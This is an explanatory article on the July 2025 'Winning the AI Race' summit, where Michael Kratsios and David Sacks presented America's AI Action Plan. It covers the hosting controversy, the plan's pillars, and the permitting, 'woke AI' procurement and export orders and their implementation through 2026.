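# Michael Kratsios and the launch of America's AI Action Plan at the "Winning the AI Race" summit, July 2025

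## What was the summit, and who staged it?

"Winning the AI Race" was a half-day summit on artificial intelligence held on July 23, 2025, at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington, D.C. Two private organizations hosted it: the All-In podcast, a talk show by four technology investors, and the Hill and Valley Forum, a group that brings technology executives and investors together with lawmakers. The same day, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a 28-page document with more than 90 recommended federal actions, and the summit was in effect its launch event. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), presented the plan on stage with David Sacks, who was both the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and a host of the podcast. Vice President JD Vance, four cabinet secretaries and the chief executives of the chipmakers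 Nvidia and AMD also appeared. President Trump gave his first major speech on AI since returning to office, then signed three executive orders (written instructions to federal agencies) in front of the audience.

### Where the plan came from

OSTP advises the president on science and technology and works mainly by coordinating regulatory agencies. It does not regulate anything itself. In Trump's first term, Kratsios was US chief technology officer, a post within OSTP, and later also served as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering, the Pentagon's senior technology post. Between the two terms, he was a managing director at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

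The plan began with an executive order of January 23, 2025. On taking office, Trump had rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Biden's order had imposed safety testing and transparency reports on major AI developers, as Lai recounted in *Trump Set to Outline AI Priorities in Speech Asserting US Edge* (2025). The January 23 order gave the president's science adviser (Kratsios), the special adviser for AI and crypto (Sacks) and the national security adviser 180 days to produce a new policy. The deadline was July 22, the day before the summit.

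In February OSTP asked the public what the plan should contain. Kratsios told the summit audience that it received more than 10,000 responses, from technology companies but also from Hollywood actors, and that the volume had surprised everyone involved. His office worked through many of them and then consulted the federal agencies whose work touches AI, according to the machine transcript in Speak AI's *Winning the AI Race*. Some responses were detailed policy proposals. Lai reported that OpenAI asked for federal law to override state AI laws for companies that opted in and gave the federal government access to their models for safety testing.

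Accounts differ on who wrote the plan. Goldman (2025) named Sacks and Sriram Krishnan in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, a report from the summit for Fortune. Krishnan was a senior White House policy adviser and a former investor at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. A month earlier, the law firm Mintz had called Sacks the plan's "lead architect" in *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President's Plan* (2025). Lai described Sacks and Kratsios as jointly in charge. Others credit Dean Ball, a policy adviser at OSTP that spring and summer, with most of the drafting.

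Most of this is consistent if leading the work is treated as separate from writing the text. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the published plan. Rubio was by then national security adviser as well as secretary of state, so the signatures match the posts in the January order. Sacks said on stage that Kratsios's office had done "a ton of work" on the plan. But the organizers' press release, which survives in Whom You Know's *President Donald J. Trump to Deliver Keynote Address* (2025), names only Sacks among the "principal authors". Kratsios is presumably among the "other high ranking Cabinet and Administration officials".

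### The two hosts

All-In is a podcast about business, technology and politics hosted by Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Friedberg and Sacks. It gets about six million downloads a month, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Top Tech Goon Uses White House Gig to Promote His Podcast*. The four hosts also run a large annual conference in Los Angeles.

Sacks told the audience that his relationship with Trump, which led to the offer of a government job, began when Trump appeared on the All-In podcast about a year earlier. Goldman noted that Sacks had also held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in 2024. He was a "special government employee", a category that lets outside experts work for the government for up to 130 days while keeping some private business interests. Sacks took no salary, kept his place at the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and continued to co-host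 the podcast. On July 23 he therefore co-hosted a discussion of a policy he had helped write, and he opened the interview with Kratsios.

The Hill and Valley Forum takes its name from Capitol Hill and Silicon Valley. According to the forum's *Why We're Here*, it started with a few informal talks that brought together officials and technology executives, who seldom met, and it aims to be a neutral place for them to deal with each other directly. 2025 was the fourth year of its main annual gathering. Its co-founders are Jacob Helberg, Delian Asparouhov of the venture firm Founders Fund and Christian Garrett of the investment firm 137 Ventures.

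Helberg also had a government role. The press release listed him as an adviser to the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Trump had also nominated him as under secretary of state for economic affairs, the State Department's senior economic post, but the Senate had not yet confirmed him. Helberg said from the stage that he had told senators at his confirmation hearing that the country was in an AI race. Each host organization thus had a co-founder or co-host who was working for the administration.

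One of the hosts said on stage that organizing the event had taken "just, like, the last ten days", while Calacanis spoke of a couple of weeks and thanked Friedberg's and Helberg's teams for the work. Press coverage from that week suggests that the billing changed. On July 15 Lai, relying on an unnamed administration official, described the organizers as Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts and did not mention Hill and Valley. Two days later Axios (2025) reported that the podcast and the Forum were producing the event together.

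### The program

The Mellon Auditorium is a neoclassical hall where President Franklin Roosevelt announced military conscription in 1940 and the founding members of NATO signed their treaty in 1949. For the summit, the organizers furnished it as a podcast set. Goldman described plush white chairs in front of American flags, patriotic music, videos of giant data centers and factories, and an audience of several hundred people who stood and cheered when Vance came on.

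Friedberg explained the thinking behind the guest list at the start. The organizers wanted companies in industries that AI had made possible, then companies in the industries that AI itself depends on, such as mining, energy, chips and data centers, and finally officials who could talk about the government's part. The recordings that All-In (2025) released over the next day follow that order fairly closely:

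| Part of the program | Who spoke |
|---|---|
| Opening | The podcast hosts and Helberg, then Kratsios |
| Companies using AI | Chris Power (Hadrian, automated factories), Jake Loosararian (Gecko Robotics, inspection robots), Shyam Sankar (Palantir, data software), Paul Buchheit (Y Combinator, startup funding) |
| Small business | Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration |
| Vice president | JD Vance |
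| Companies supplying AI | James Litinsky (MP Materials, rare earths), Lisa Su (AMD, chips), Chase Lochmiller (Crusoe, data centers), Jensen Huang (Nvidia, chips) |
| Cabinet | Scott Bessent (Treasury), Doug Burgum (Interior) with Chris Wright (Energy), Howard Lutnick (Commerce) |
| President | Trump's speech, then the signing |

Kratsios's slot lasted about nine minutes, near the beginning of the summit. Trump's part lasted 54 minutes before the signing started. Kratsios returned to the stage later in the day, and Rochlin (2025) photographed him there with Trump and Sacks (*All-In and Hill & Valley Forum Host "Winning The AI Race"*).

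Many of the companies featured were in hardware and industry. None of the sessions featured OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft, although the plan concerned their products more directly than anyone's. The organizers also gave no session to a labor union, a consumer group or a researcher on AI safety. The people on stage were officials of one administration and executives who stood to gain from a faster build-out, although Calacanis told the audience that the issue "transcends party" and involved hard debate. Fortune (2025) called the day a "victory lap" for the "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as quickly as possible, and named Sacks as their leader in Washington.

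The New York Stock Exchange and the payments company Visa sponsored the event. All-In thanked them as "partners" in the notes to its recordings "for making this happen". The exchange also sent its own video team, and NYSE's *Winning the AI Race* collects the team's interviews there with startup founders, including the heads of the voice-cloning company Resemble AI and the code-search company Sourcegraph.

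### The dispute over the hosting

The sponsorship became part of a public fight over Sacks's position on November 30, 2025, when the New York Times published an investigation headlined "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". Most of it concerned Sacks's investments and his role in chip exports and cryptocurrency law, but the summit was one of its examples. The Times had seen a proposal that asked sponsors for $1 million in exchange for access to a private reception and other benefits at an event "bringing together President Donald Trump and leading A.I. innovators". The Daily Beast, citing the Times, reported that Sacks had planned for All-In to host the summit alone until Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, demanded a second host so that the event would not amount to a government endorsement of the podcast.

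In July, press coverage went from naming one host to naming two within 48 hours. That is consistent with this story but doesn't show why the change happened. If Wiles did want distance between the White House and the hosts, adding Hill and Valley was a modest remedy. The podcast was no longer the sole beneficiary of the president's appearance, but the change also brought in Helberg, who had an advisory role at the White House and a nomination pending.

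Sacks answered the same day by posting a four-page letter to the Times from Clare Locke, a defamation law firm. TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'* reports that his lawyers accused the paper of falsely implying that All-In had sought financial gain from the summit, and wrote that Sacks had forfeited any podcast revenue connected to AI or crypto companies. In his own post, quoted in Protos's *David Sacks sends silly legal threat to the New York Times*, Sacks dismissed the idea that anyone had promised access to the president. His side has also said that All-In lost money on the event and that no VIP reception took place.

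These denials are compatible with most of what the Times reported. An event can charge its sponsors a great deal and still lose money, and organizers can drop a reception that a sales proposal offered. The promise to forfeit revenue might not cover what Visa and the New York Stock Exchange paid, because neither is an AI or crypto company in the ordinary sense. If the summit ran at a loss, there was no profit to share, and the remaining benefit to All-In was publicity, which Wiles reportedly worried about. The Times counted about $21 million in ticket sales for the podcast's 2025 conference, up from $15 million the year before. Nobody has shown how much of that increase, if any, came from Sacks's government job.

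The wider argument was about Sacks's investments. The Times counted 708 technology holdings, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. *It's good business to be the U.S. AI and crypto czar* (Nusca, 2025) listed Palantir among the companies in which he still had a stake, and Palantir's chief technology officer was a guest on July 23. Sacks had sold other holdings, including Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. For what he kept, he relied on ethics waivers, in which the government explains why an official may work on matters that affect his own finances. His lawyers wrote that he had taken every step the Office of Government Ethics found necessary, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025). Sacks said on his podcast that he had given up positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him money.

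Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), a report by NPR. She said they lacked any objective analysis and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Her objection is stronger than the one based on the number of investments, because Sacks's main defense is that the ethics office gave its approval, which settles the matter only if its review was serious. Dozens of technology executives and investors, including Marc Benioff of Salesforce, publicly defended Sacks. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a longtime opponent of the technology industry's influence, attacked him in the Times but told NPR that the conflicts bothered him less than Sacks's judgment did. The Times stood by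 its reporting.

Sacks no longer held the AI and crypto post by June 2026, according to a picture caption in *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies* (Nusca, 2026). He remained a host of All-In, and the podcast kept its connection to the White House. That September, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) discussed the podcast's influence on the president's AI policy.

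## What did Kratsios say, and how was the plan framed?

In his nine minutes on stage, Kratsios explained two of the plan's three pillars and took three questions from the podcast's hosts. He explained the third pillar, which he calls AI exports, at other events over the next two weeks.

### On stage

Sacks spoke first and named the pillars. The first was innovation, since, he said, a country cannot regulate its way to victory. The second was infrastructure, meaning data centers, energy and manufacturing in the United States. He called the third "the AI ecosystem" and compared it to Silicon Valley, where the company with the most developers and the most apps on its platform tends to dominate. He said the United States should do the same by creating the "AI stack" (the chips, data centers, models and applications that make up an AI system) for the entire world.

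The published plan calls this pillar international diplomacy and security, and Goldman used that label in reporting Sacks's remarks. The word "ecosystem" comes from the plan's introduction, and TIME (2025) quoted its claim that whoever has the largest ecosystem "will set global AI standards". The plan's label includes keeping the most advanced chips out of China, while Sacks's version covered only sales.

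Kratsios first discussed the public comments, then the plan's title. He said many countries had published AI strategies in the previous five or six years, but this was an action plan, made up of things the government could accomplish "in the next six to nine months". The plan's introduction, in the copy posted by Chiang, uses the less specific phrase "near-term execution".

On innovation, Kratsios argued that no single law would ever really regulate AI, because companies will build it into drones, self-driving cars and medical diagnostics, which different agencies already oversee. Deregulation therefore means getting many agencies to make room for AI in their own fields. He developed the point a week later at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where he contrasted his approach with the European Union's AI Act, which applies across industries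 (CSIS transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). He said the Food and Drug Administration's experts on diagnostics should write the rules for AI diagnostics, just as the highway safety agency regulated cars before they contained much electronics and learned as the technology changed. He also raised the question of whether these agencies understand AI well enough, and answered that they do and will get better.

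He argued this part of his case most fully, and it works well for AI built into a product. It is less helpful for a general-purpose model, which people may use for medical questions, legal drafting and homework. No sector regulator is responsible for such a model as a whole, and nobody on stage asked who should be responsible for it.

On innovation, Kratsios also said that language models had become very good at writing code, but that the government holds data that could help AI make discoveries in materials science and medicine. He gave the Energy Department's national laboratories as an example. For infrastructure, the plan calls for categorical exclusions, which let federal agencies approve a class of projects without a detailed environmental review. Kratsios said these could allow data centers and power generation on federal land, and that other measures would speed up construction further.

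He got no further before Calacanis asked about talent, saying he wanted to reach the subject "before we run out of time".

### The hosts' three questions

Calacanis asked how the administration would recruit the world's best AI researchers. He noted that it had sent "different signals" and offered to leave deportations out of the discussion. Kratsios talked mainly about the companies building data centers, which he said could not find enough electricians and heating and cooling technicians. The plan directs the Labor Department and other agencies to train more of them, he said. He also said the country should attract the greatest scientists and engineers, but he did not mention visas, so the question went largely unanswered.

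At CSIS, Kratsios gave an example of the shortage. The head of the company helping to build Stargate, a huge data center project in Texas, had told him that the company was flying in electricians from more than 40 states. This is good evidence that the training programs are needed, but it is irrelevant to whether a foreign researcher can get a visa.

Vance came closer to answering Calacanis later in the program, as Speak AI's transcript of his session shows. The president wanted "the very best and the brightest" to settle in America, he said, but Vance objected to companies that lay off thousands of Americans and then apply for foreign visas. His example was Microsoft, which he said had laid off about 9,000 people. When asked what Microsoft had told him, he admitted he had not yet spoken to the company.

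Palihapitiya asked the second question, which was whether the government would open its scientific data to everyone or license it to American companies, although Speak AI's machine transcript attributes the end of the question to Kratsios. Kratsios said the government had generally favored openness but officials had given the idea "a lot of lip service." The main obstacle was format, because messy and inconsistent data is of little use for AI. He said the tax and spending law Trump had signed that month gave the Energy Department $150 million for an AI-for-science program that would work on the problem. This was his most direct answer, but it didn't address the Food and Drug Administration's data, which Palihapitiya had also mentioned and which is harder to open because of company secrets and patients' privacy.

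Friedberg then asked whether federal law should override state laws on AI, which lawyers call preemption. He said that states had proposed or passed more than a thousand such laws. Kratsios replied that the plan dealt with what the executive branch could do alone, and that preemption was mostly a matter for Congress. He was correct about who has the power, but he didn't say what the administration wanted.

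Sacks said a "patchwork of 50 different state regimes" would hobble American companies while China treated AI as a national priority, but "we weren't ready to declare a policy yet". He expected the government to look at the issue over the next year or so.

Trump did not wait that long. He began speaking at 5:21 that afternoon, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025), and called for "one common sense federal standard that supersedes all states". He said someone had warned him beforehand that this was unpopular. In Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, he argued that under 50 sets of rules the strictest state effectively governs everyone, because a company has to satisfy it. That can happen when a company sells one product nationwide, and Trump compared it to California's car emissions rules. But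 neither he nor Sacks named a state AI law that had held a company back. The figure of a thousand also combined bills with laws, though most of the burden they described would come only from laws.

By July 30 Kratsios was citing the president's speech as the administration's position, though he still left the solution to Congress. Trump did not sign an order on a national framework until December 11, and the White House sent recommendations to Congress in March 2026. The recommendations still did not resolve the question of overriding state law, according to Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* (2026).

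### The missing third pillar

No host asked Kratsios about exports. This seems to have been an accident of timing, since he and Sacks had outlined all three pillars on a press call that morning (Fox News, 2025). He discussed exports the next day at Meridian, a Washington diplomacy organization. According to Meridian's summary, *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he started from the premise that Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, had become the default supplier in much of the world, and that many countries found its networks too cumbersome to replace even after security warnings.

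Kratsios listed the three pillars at CSIS and said the third was "all about AI exports". The idea came from his work in Trump's first term, when he tried to persuade foreign technology ministers to remove Huawei equipment. They often refused, he said, even though he considered the Western alternatives better, because the United States could not put together a convenient package. He thought the stakes were higher with AI. He expected governments to feed tax files, health records and even campsite bookings into the models that run their public services, and said it would be "a huge problem" if those models were not American.

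His interviewer, Gregory Allen, had worked on AI at the Pentagon and praised the plan repeatedly, but he also raised the main objection, asking why American AI companies needed help when foreign buyers were already lining up. Kratsios gave two reasons. The first was that a technology chief at an American company compares cloud providers, models and applications as part of the job, while a minister in a smaller country may know only that the country wants AI and would find a ready-made bundle easier to buy. The second was that the government's export lenders know how to finance a port or an airplane, and he wanted them to learn to finance AI.

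Both reasons are plausible, but the Huawei story supports the second better than the first. Kratsios said that "we actually have a U.S. alternative" this time, so one cause of the earlier failure is gone, but the price and the terms of the loan remain. The story also supports Sacks's argument about ecosystems more strongly for some products than for others. Replacing a telecom network or a data center is expensive, so the first seller has a lasting advantage. Customers can switch models much more easily, especially open-weight ones that they can download and run themselves.

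On August 5 Kratsios took the offer to Incheon, South Korea, where ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) were meeting. "American AI is open for business," he told them, according to the prepared text, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025). He promised packages that would respect each country's "AI sovereignty", and he recommended open-weight models to governments that could not send sensitive data to a private company's system. This addressed an objection his CSIS argument invites, that a government with reason to worry about a Chinese model handling its citizens' records might worry about an American one too. He also named American property rights and even the country's "endless lawsuits" as protections for foreign customers.

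He then told the ministers they could follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" and be left behind, or accept America's handshake and make a deal. The prepared text refers to competitor nations that follow American innovations but never names China, an APEC member, so he used Europe, which was not a party to the meeting, as the warning.

The third pillar thus had several names within two weeks, and Trump's list was different altogether:

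| Version | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published plan | Innovation | Infrastructure | International diplomacy and security |
| Sacks, July 23 | Innovation | Infrastructure | AI ecosystem |
| Trump, July 23 | Infrastructure | Exports | "Getting rid of woke" |
| Kratsios at CSIS, July 30 | Innovation | Infrastructure | AI exports |
| Kratsios at APEC, August 5 | Innovation | Infrastructure | AI diplomacy |

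Trump's three items match the three orders he was about to sign, on data center permits, exports and "woke" AI in government purchasing, so he probably took his list from the orders rather than the plan. Kratsios described the third pillar only in terms of exports, and did so again in a 2026 All-In recording.

### A race with China

Almost everyone described AI as a race. The plan's first sentence describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance", and its introduction refers to victory in the space race. Sacks said the consequences of losing would be "unthinkable". In the official announcement, reproduced in White House (2025), Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". Trump told the audience that American children would not live on a planet controlled by adversaries' algorithms, and that the contest would test the country more than anything "since the dawn of the space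 age".

Carvão (2025), in *AI Action Plan Channels Rally Energy, Ignites US Policy Debate*, described the keynote as mixing campaign showmanship with concrete proposals. Trump moved from tariffs to coal to women's sports, but he returned to the space theme at the end, with Americans planting their flag on the moon. Three days later Sacks (2025) compared the speech to President Kennedy's declaration of the space race. Kratsios repeated the comparison in Incheon and said history would prove Sacks right.

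The comparison has a weakness, which Kratsios partly acknowledged in the same speech. The moon race had a goal anyone could recognize, while the AI race, he said, "has no finish line". Allen had pressed him on this at CSIS, asking how he would measure whether America was building data centers fast enough. Kratsios said he would track the time from a permit application to approval and the start of construction. That is a sensible measure of permitting reform, but not of who is ahead in AI. Another difference is that the government funded the moon program, whereas Trump said private companies could and should make virtually all of the investment in AI infrastructure.

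The speakers disagreed on how close the race was. Trump said that the United States was leading China "very substantially", and Kratsios told APEC that its lead in AI infrastructure and applications was "commanding". But CIO Dive reported that Sacks, before the summit, had put China perhaps "three to six months" behind. The claims are compatible if Sacks meant the quality of the best models and Kratsios meant the whole package of technology that the United States was selling. They still served different purposes, because a narrow lead makes regulation look dangerous, while a wide one makes American technology look like the safe purchase.

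The speakers gave little argument for the race itself. Palihapitiya argued that the country that masters AI will take most of the economic gains, and that economic supremacy then brings military dominance. Nobody questioned either step or asked what would happen if two countries had similar systems. Vance was more careful than the rest. He called China a useful benchmark but said too much attention to it could become "a little bit of a crutch" and distract Americans from building good things. If the country regulated itself to death and China caught up, he said, America's own leaders would be to blame.

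Vance assumed in his warning that regulation might slow the country down, and Kratsios assumed the same about the recent past. He said at CSIS that fear had driven "almost all" of the Biden administration's policy decisions on AI, and Vance spoke of a "deep seated fear of the future". Kratsios offered some evidence, criticizing Biden's order for singling out models by the amount of computation used to train them, a threshold he called arbitrary and already out of date. If he was right, the order was badly designed, but that does not establish that fear was the motive, since a government can ask for tests without being afraid of the technology. At the summit, Palihapitiya also expressed fear, describing foreign competitors as an "existential risk" to America's place as a superpower.

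Friedberg said the press was wrong about jobs and called AI "an incredible job creation engine". Chris Power of Hadrian, one of the companies on stage, said the company's next factory, in Arizona, would create more than 350 jobs, and that none of its workers had come from a factory background. Trump promised work for electricians and heating and cooling technicians. These are real jobs, but factory hiring and data center construction show little about how AI will affect office workers or drivers.

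Calacanis, another of the hosts, raised that problem with Vance. He said that self-driving cars would displace drivers, that each humanoid robot might replace five or six factory workers, and that nobody in the industry knew how fast it would happen. Vance replied that if robots were taking everyone's jobs, output per worker would be soaring, but it was flat. He added that the country had more bank tellers than before the cash machine was introduced. His point about productivity is a fair answer to anyone who thought mass displacement had already begun by July 2025, but it doesn't show what later systems will do. The plan itself made some allowance for job losses by including retraining for workers displaced by automation, according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*.

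## What did the plan and the three orders direct, and what came of them?

The plan is mostly a list of assignments. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations. Many name the agency that should act, but almost none has a deadline. Many also begin with "explore", "convene" or "consider", so an agency can complete them by holding a meeting. The three orders Trump signed at the summit turned some recommendations into instructions, a few with dates, which makes them easier to check.

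### The plan, pillar by pillar

The innovation pillar starts with deregulation. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), OSTP should ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, then work with agencies to change them. The pillar also directs the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI's effects on jobs. OSTP published its request for comments in September 2025, and CAISI released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek within days.

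For infrastructure, the plan calls on agencies to write categorical exclusions for data centers and find federal land to build them on. It also recommends keeping existing power plants from closing early and connecting reliable new ones to the grid faster. To deal with the shortage of electricians that Kratsios described, it calls on the Labor and Commerce departments to identify the occupations the build-out needs most and help employers design training for them.

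The third pillar directs the Commerce Department to gather export packages from groups of companies. Most of the rest concerns keeping technology away from rivals. The plan suggests using location checks built into advanced chips to detect smuggling, and new controls on the parts of chipmaking machines, since existing rules mainly cover complete machines. If allies sell what the United States withholds, the plan recommends tariffs to press them to follow U.S. controls.

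### Faster permits for data centers

The permitting order, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, helps "qualifying projects". A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, if it protects national security, or if the secretary of defense, interior, commerce or energy designates it. The order defines a data center project as a facility needing more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes, so any data center that fits the definition qualifies. The $500 million test matters for supporting projects such as transmission lines and chip factories. The order's list of covered power sources includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not wind or solar.

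Agencies had ten days to tell the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that coordinates environmental reviews, which of their existing exclusions might help. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had 180 days, until January 19, 2026, to write guidance on reusing polluted sites. The Army also had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit for building in wetlands and streams. The order set no deadline for new exclusions, leases of federal land, or the loans and grants that Commerce was supposed to arrange.

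An order like this can tell agencies how to use powers they already have, but it cannot amend the Clean Air Act or provide money that Congress has not appropriated. It also has no effect on local zoning, state permits or the wait for a grid connection, any of which can delay a data center longer than a federal review does.

The federal land program moved fastest. On July 24, 2025, the day after the summit, the Energy Department named four sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Much of this speed came from work that began before the plan. The department had listed 16 candidate sites in April, and Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, which Trump's order revoked, had also offered federal land. In October the Air Force invited proposals for land on five of its bases. On permits,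 the EPA said in September that companies could start building before they had an air permit, but only the parts of a site that emit no pollution.

### The data center exclusion, step by step

The categorical exclusion, the infrastructure measure Kratsios named on stage, shows how many steps it takes to get from a recommendation to a finished building.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. If a company wants to lease Energy Department land for a 150-megawatt data center, the lease is a federal action. The department would normally write an environmental assessment, which by law should take no more than a year, or a full impact statement, which should take no more than two. If a categorical exclusion covers the lease, the department only has to confirm that the project fits the category and that the site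 has no unusual feature, such as an endangered species, that requires further review.

The plan recommended new exclusions for data center work that "normally" has no significant effect on the environment, and that agencies adopt each other's exclusions where possible. The order repeated both ideas and put the Council on Environmental Quality in charge of coordination. Before applying an exclusion to a project, an agency must still establish it in its own procedures, or adopt another agency's after consulting that agency and telling the public. It is unclear whether any data center project has yet used one of these new exclusions.

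The word "normally" is also a problem for the largest projects. A campus that burns gas in its own turbines and draws heavily on local water may well have a significant effect, and an agency that excluded it would risk a lawsuit. That risk fell in May 2025, because the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on environmental reviews. Exclusions are still better suited to a new substation or a building on an existing industrial site.

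Many data centers would gain nothing either way, because a company that builds on private land without federal money or a federal permit doesn't need this kind of review. The order widened that group by presuming that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. That presumption could matter more than the exclusions because it also applies to private land.

### Neutral AI in federal purchasing

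The second order, Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies only to government purchases. It directs agency heads to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

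The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days, until November 20, 2025, to explain how agencies should apply the order. OMB had to let companies show neutrality by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question), and was to avoid requiring them to disclose the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). New contracts would let an agency drop a model that broke the rules and charge the company for removing it, if the company had not fixed the problem within a reasonable time. Agencies were to revise older contracts where practicable, and national security systems could get exceptions.

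OMB issued its guidance on December 11, three weeks late, as memorandum M-26-04, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. The guidance relies mainly on paperwork from vendors, who provide an acceptable use policy, documentation about the model and a way for users to report bad answers. Large developers already publish much of this, so the guidance probably required less of them than the order's title suggests.

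Its effect on contracts is hard to measure for the same reason. A company can comply without changing its model, and an agency that quietly chooses a different vendor leaves little evidence of its reasons. The removal charge is the strongest tool in the order because a company that breaches would have to pay, but an agency would first have to show that a bias was intentional. Models can pick up a political slant from their training data without anyone putting it there, and the second principle barely addresses that kind of bias.

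### Exporting the American stack

The third order made Kratsios's export idea a Commerce Department program. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to set up the program, then invite proposals from groups of companies. Each proposal had to offer a full-stack export package of hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security and applications. It also had to name target countries, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, list the federal help the group wanted and comply with export controls.

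Under the order, the packages that Commerce selects are to get priority access to loans and guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. Federal lenders and development agencies could already offer all of these, and the order gives them no new money. It adds the priority and a State Department-led group to coordinate the agencies. These additions address Kratsios's point that export lenders needed to learn to finance AI.

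According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, Commerce launched the program on October 21, 2025, 90 days after the order. But the order set no date for inviting proposals, and companies could not submit any until April 1, 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asked for standing packages that American officials could show to foreign governments. The window closed on June 30, and the International Trade Administration (2026) reported 78 applications. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that Commerce and State were short of staff for the work.

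On November 16, 2026, almost 16 months after the order, Commerce named the first 33 groups. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the groups, and some lead more than one (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026). By then the program was called American SI Exports because the administration had started using "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI. The benefits include faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

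Selection gives a group access to government support, but not a sale. By early December, only three weeks after the selection, no selected group had announced an export contract through the program. The lack of announced contracts is therefore better evidence of the slow start than of weak demand.

A second route opened on November 30 for companies that already have a particular deal in view. They need to supply only the parts of the stack that the deal requires. This route suits buyers who know what they want, and they may outnumber those looking for a ready-made bundle. The change is sensible, but it moves away from Kratsios's case for such bundles.

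In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in June that the administration should use the program as a tool of foreign policy and not simply approve deals the industry would pursue anyway. Gregory Allen had raised a similar doubt at CSIS. The list of selected companies gives that doubt some support, because Microsoft and IBM already have sales staff worldwide. A better test of the program will be whether the first contracts go to countries that would otherwise have bought from Huawei or could not have paid without an American loan.

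The largest recent export deal came about separately. On November 23 Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The announcement traces the deal to Trump's agreement with Qatar in May 2025, two months before the plan, and does not mention the exports program. Up to 100,000 of the chips are for Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for American-operated data centers in Qatar.

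### Selling chips and withholding them

The plan calls for putting American AI hardware in as many friendly countries as possible. It also describes denying advanced computing power to adversaries as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". These aims conflict whenever a chip sold to a friendly country can end up serving an adversary, and most directly over sales to China.

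Nine days before the summit, Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume selling the H20, a chip it had designed for China to stay within earlier export limits. The administration had blocked those sales in April. Kratsios defended the decision to allow them again at CSIS. The administration argued that the H20 was well below Nvidia's best products, and that Chinese developers who kept using American chips would be slower to build a market for Huawei's. This is Sacks's ecosystem argument applied to a rival. The argument has some force, since software written for Nvidia's chips is hard to move to other chips. But the H20 is good at running finished models, a large part of any AI company's need for chips, and China's government had its own reasons to push companies toward Huawei whatever Washington allowed.

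In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the U.S. government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. That December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a chip several times more powerful, in return for 25%. The Commerce Department wrote rules for case-by-case approval in January. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far better than anything the company could legally sell in China when Kratsios spoke, so the argument that China was getting only a weak chip became less convincing.

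Enforcement tightened later in 2026. On May 31 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a license for advanced chips wherever it is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license, though administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed.

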